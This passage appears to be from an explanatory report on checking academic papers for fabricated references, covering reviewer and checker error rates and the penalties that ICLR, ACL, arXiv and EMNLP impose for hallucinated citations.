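Even careful reviewers can leave many wrong verdicts when fabrications are rare. If reviewers of the 2,130 flags in the worked example confirmed 95% of the true fabrications and 5% of the false alarms, they would confirm about 126 fabricated references and 100 sound ones as fabricated. These error rates are illustrative. Reviewers are also likely to make mistakes on the same references as the checker, since a thesis or regional journal article that no database lists is hard for both to find.

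The authors are often the best source of evidence at that point. If the work is real, they can usually send a copy or name a library that holds it. If they can't, they may be able to explain what they meant to cite, as the authors who cited "Mineclip" did.

### Penalties

These errors matter more now that conferences and preprint servers punish authors for fabricated references.

ICLR treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the paper without completing the review (a desk rejection). For the 2026 conference, it used detectors of AI-written text to choose papers for closer examination. Because the detectors can be wrong, it acted only when a senior member of the programme committee found concrete evidence. The detectors do not check whether a reference exists, and Badalova and Mayr call them unsuitable for judging references. ICLR (2026) received 19,525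 valid submissions and desk-rejected 779 for violations of its procedures or content rules. Li and colleagues took their fabricated ICLR references from 647 rejected papers.

The ICLR submissions contained 700,000 references, an average of about 36 each. A checker with a 2% false-alarm rate would have flagged at least one reference in about half of the papers with entirely sound bibliographies, and ICLR would have wrongly rejected those papers if it had automatically rejected every flagged submission.

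At ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, the chairs ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, then had senior committee members review every flagged reference. The chairs rejected more than 100 of these papers, which now have to go through the normal resubmission process. The rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference. ACL's statement doesn't name the automated system or describe a chance for authors to reply before the decision. David Jurgens, one of the four chairs who signed it, also developed HalRef. If the chairs used a tool with a false-alarm rate similar to HalRef's in the five-tool test, the human review provided nearly all the protection for honest authors.

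arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as giving hallucinated references as an example. After the ban, another outlet has to accept an author's papers before arXiv will, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

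A non-existent reference is weaker evidence of unchecked AI use than arXiv's policy implies, because authors may have copied it from another paper, as Sakai and colleagues point out. It does suggest that the authors never opened the cited work. ACL's rule is based on that failure, so it applies even when the cause is unknown.

The penalties probably fall most heavily on newcomers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that senior authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than senior authors on comparable papers. A one-year ban may do more harm to someone at the start of a career than to an established researcher.

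EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has the loosest standard of proof. GPTZero says that its software will scan every bibliography submitted in 2026 and that senior committee members will verify the flags. EMNLP may desk-reject a paper with any "unverifiable" reference and bar all its authors from submitting to the 2026 and 2027 conferences. "Unverifiable" references can include real works, such as an old report that no database covers, so authors who cite one would be wise to keep a copy.
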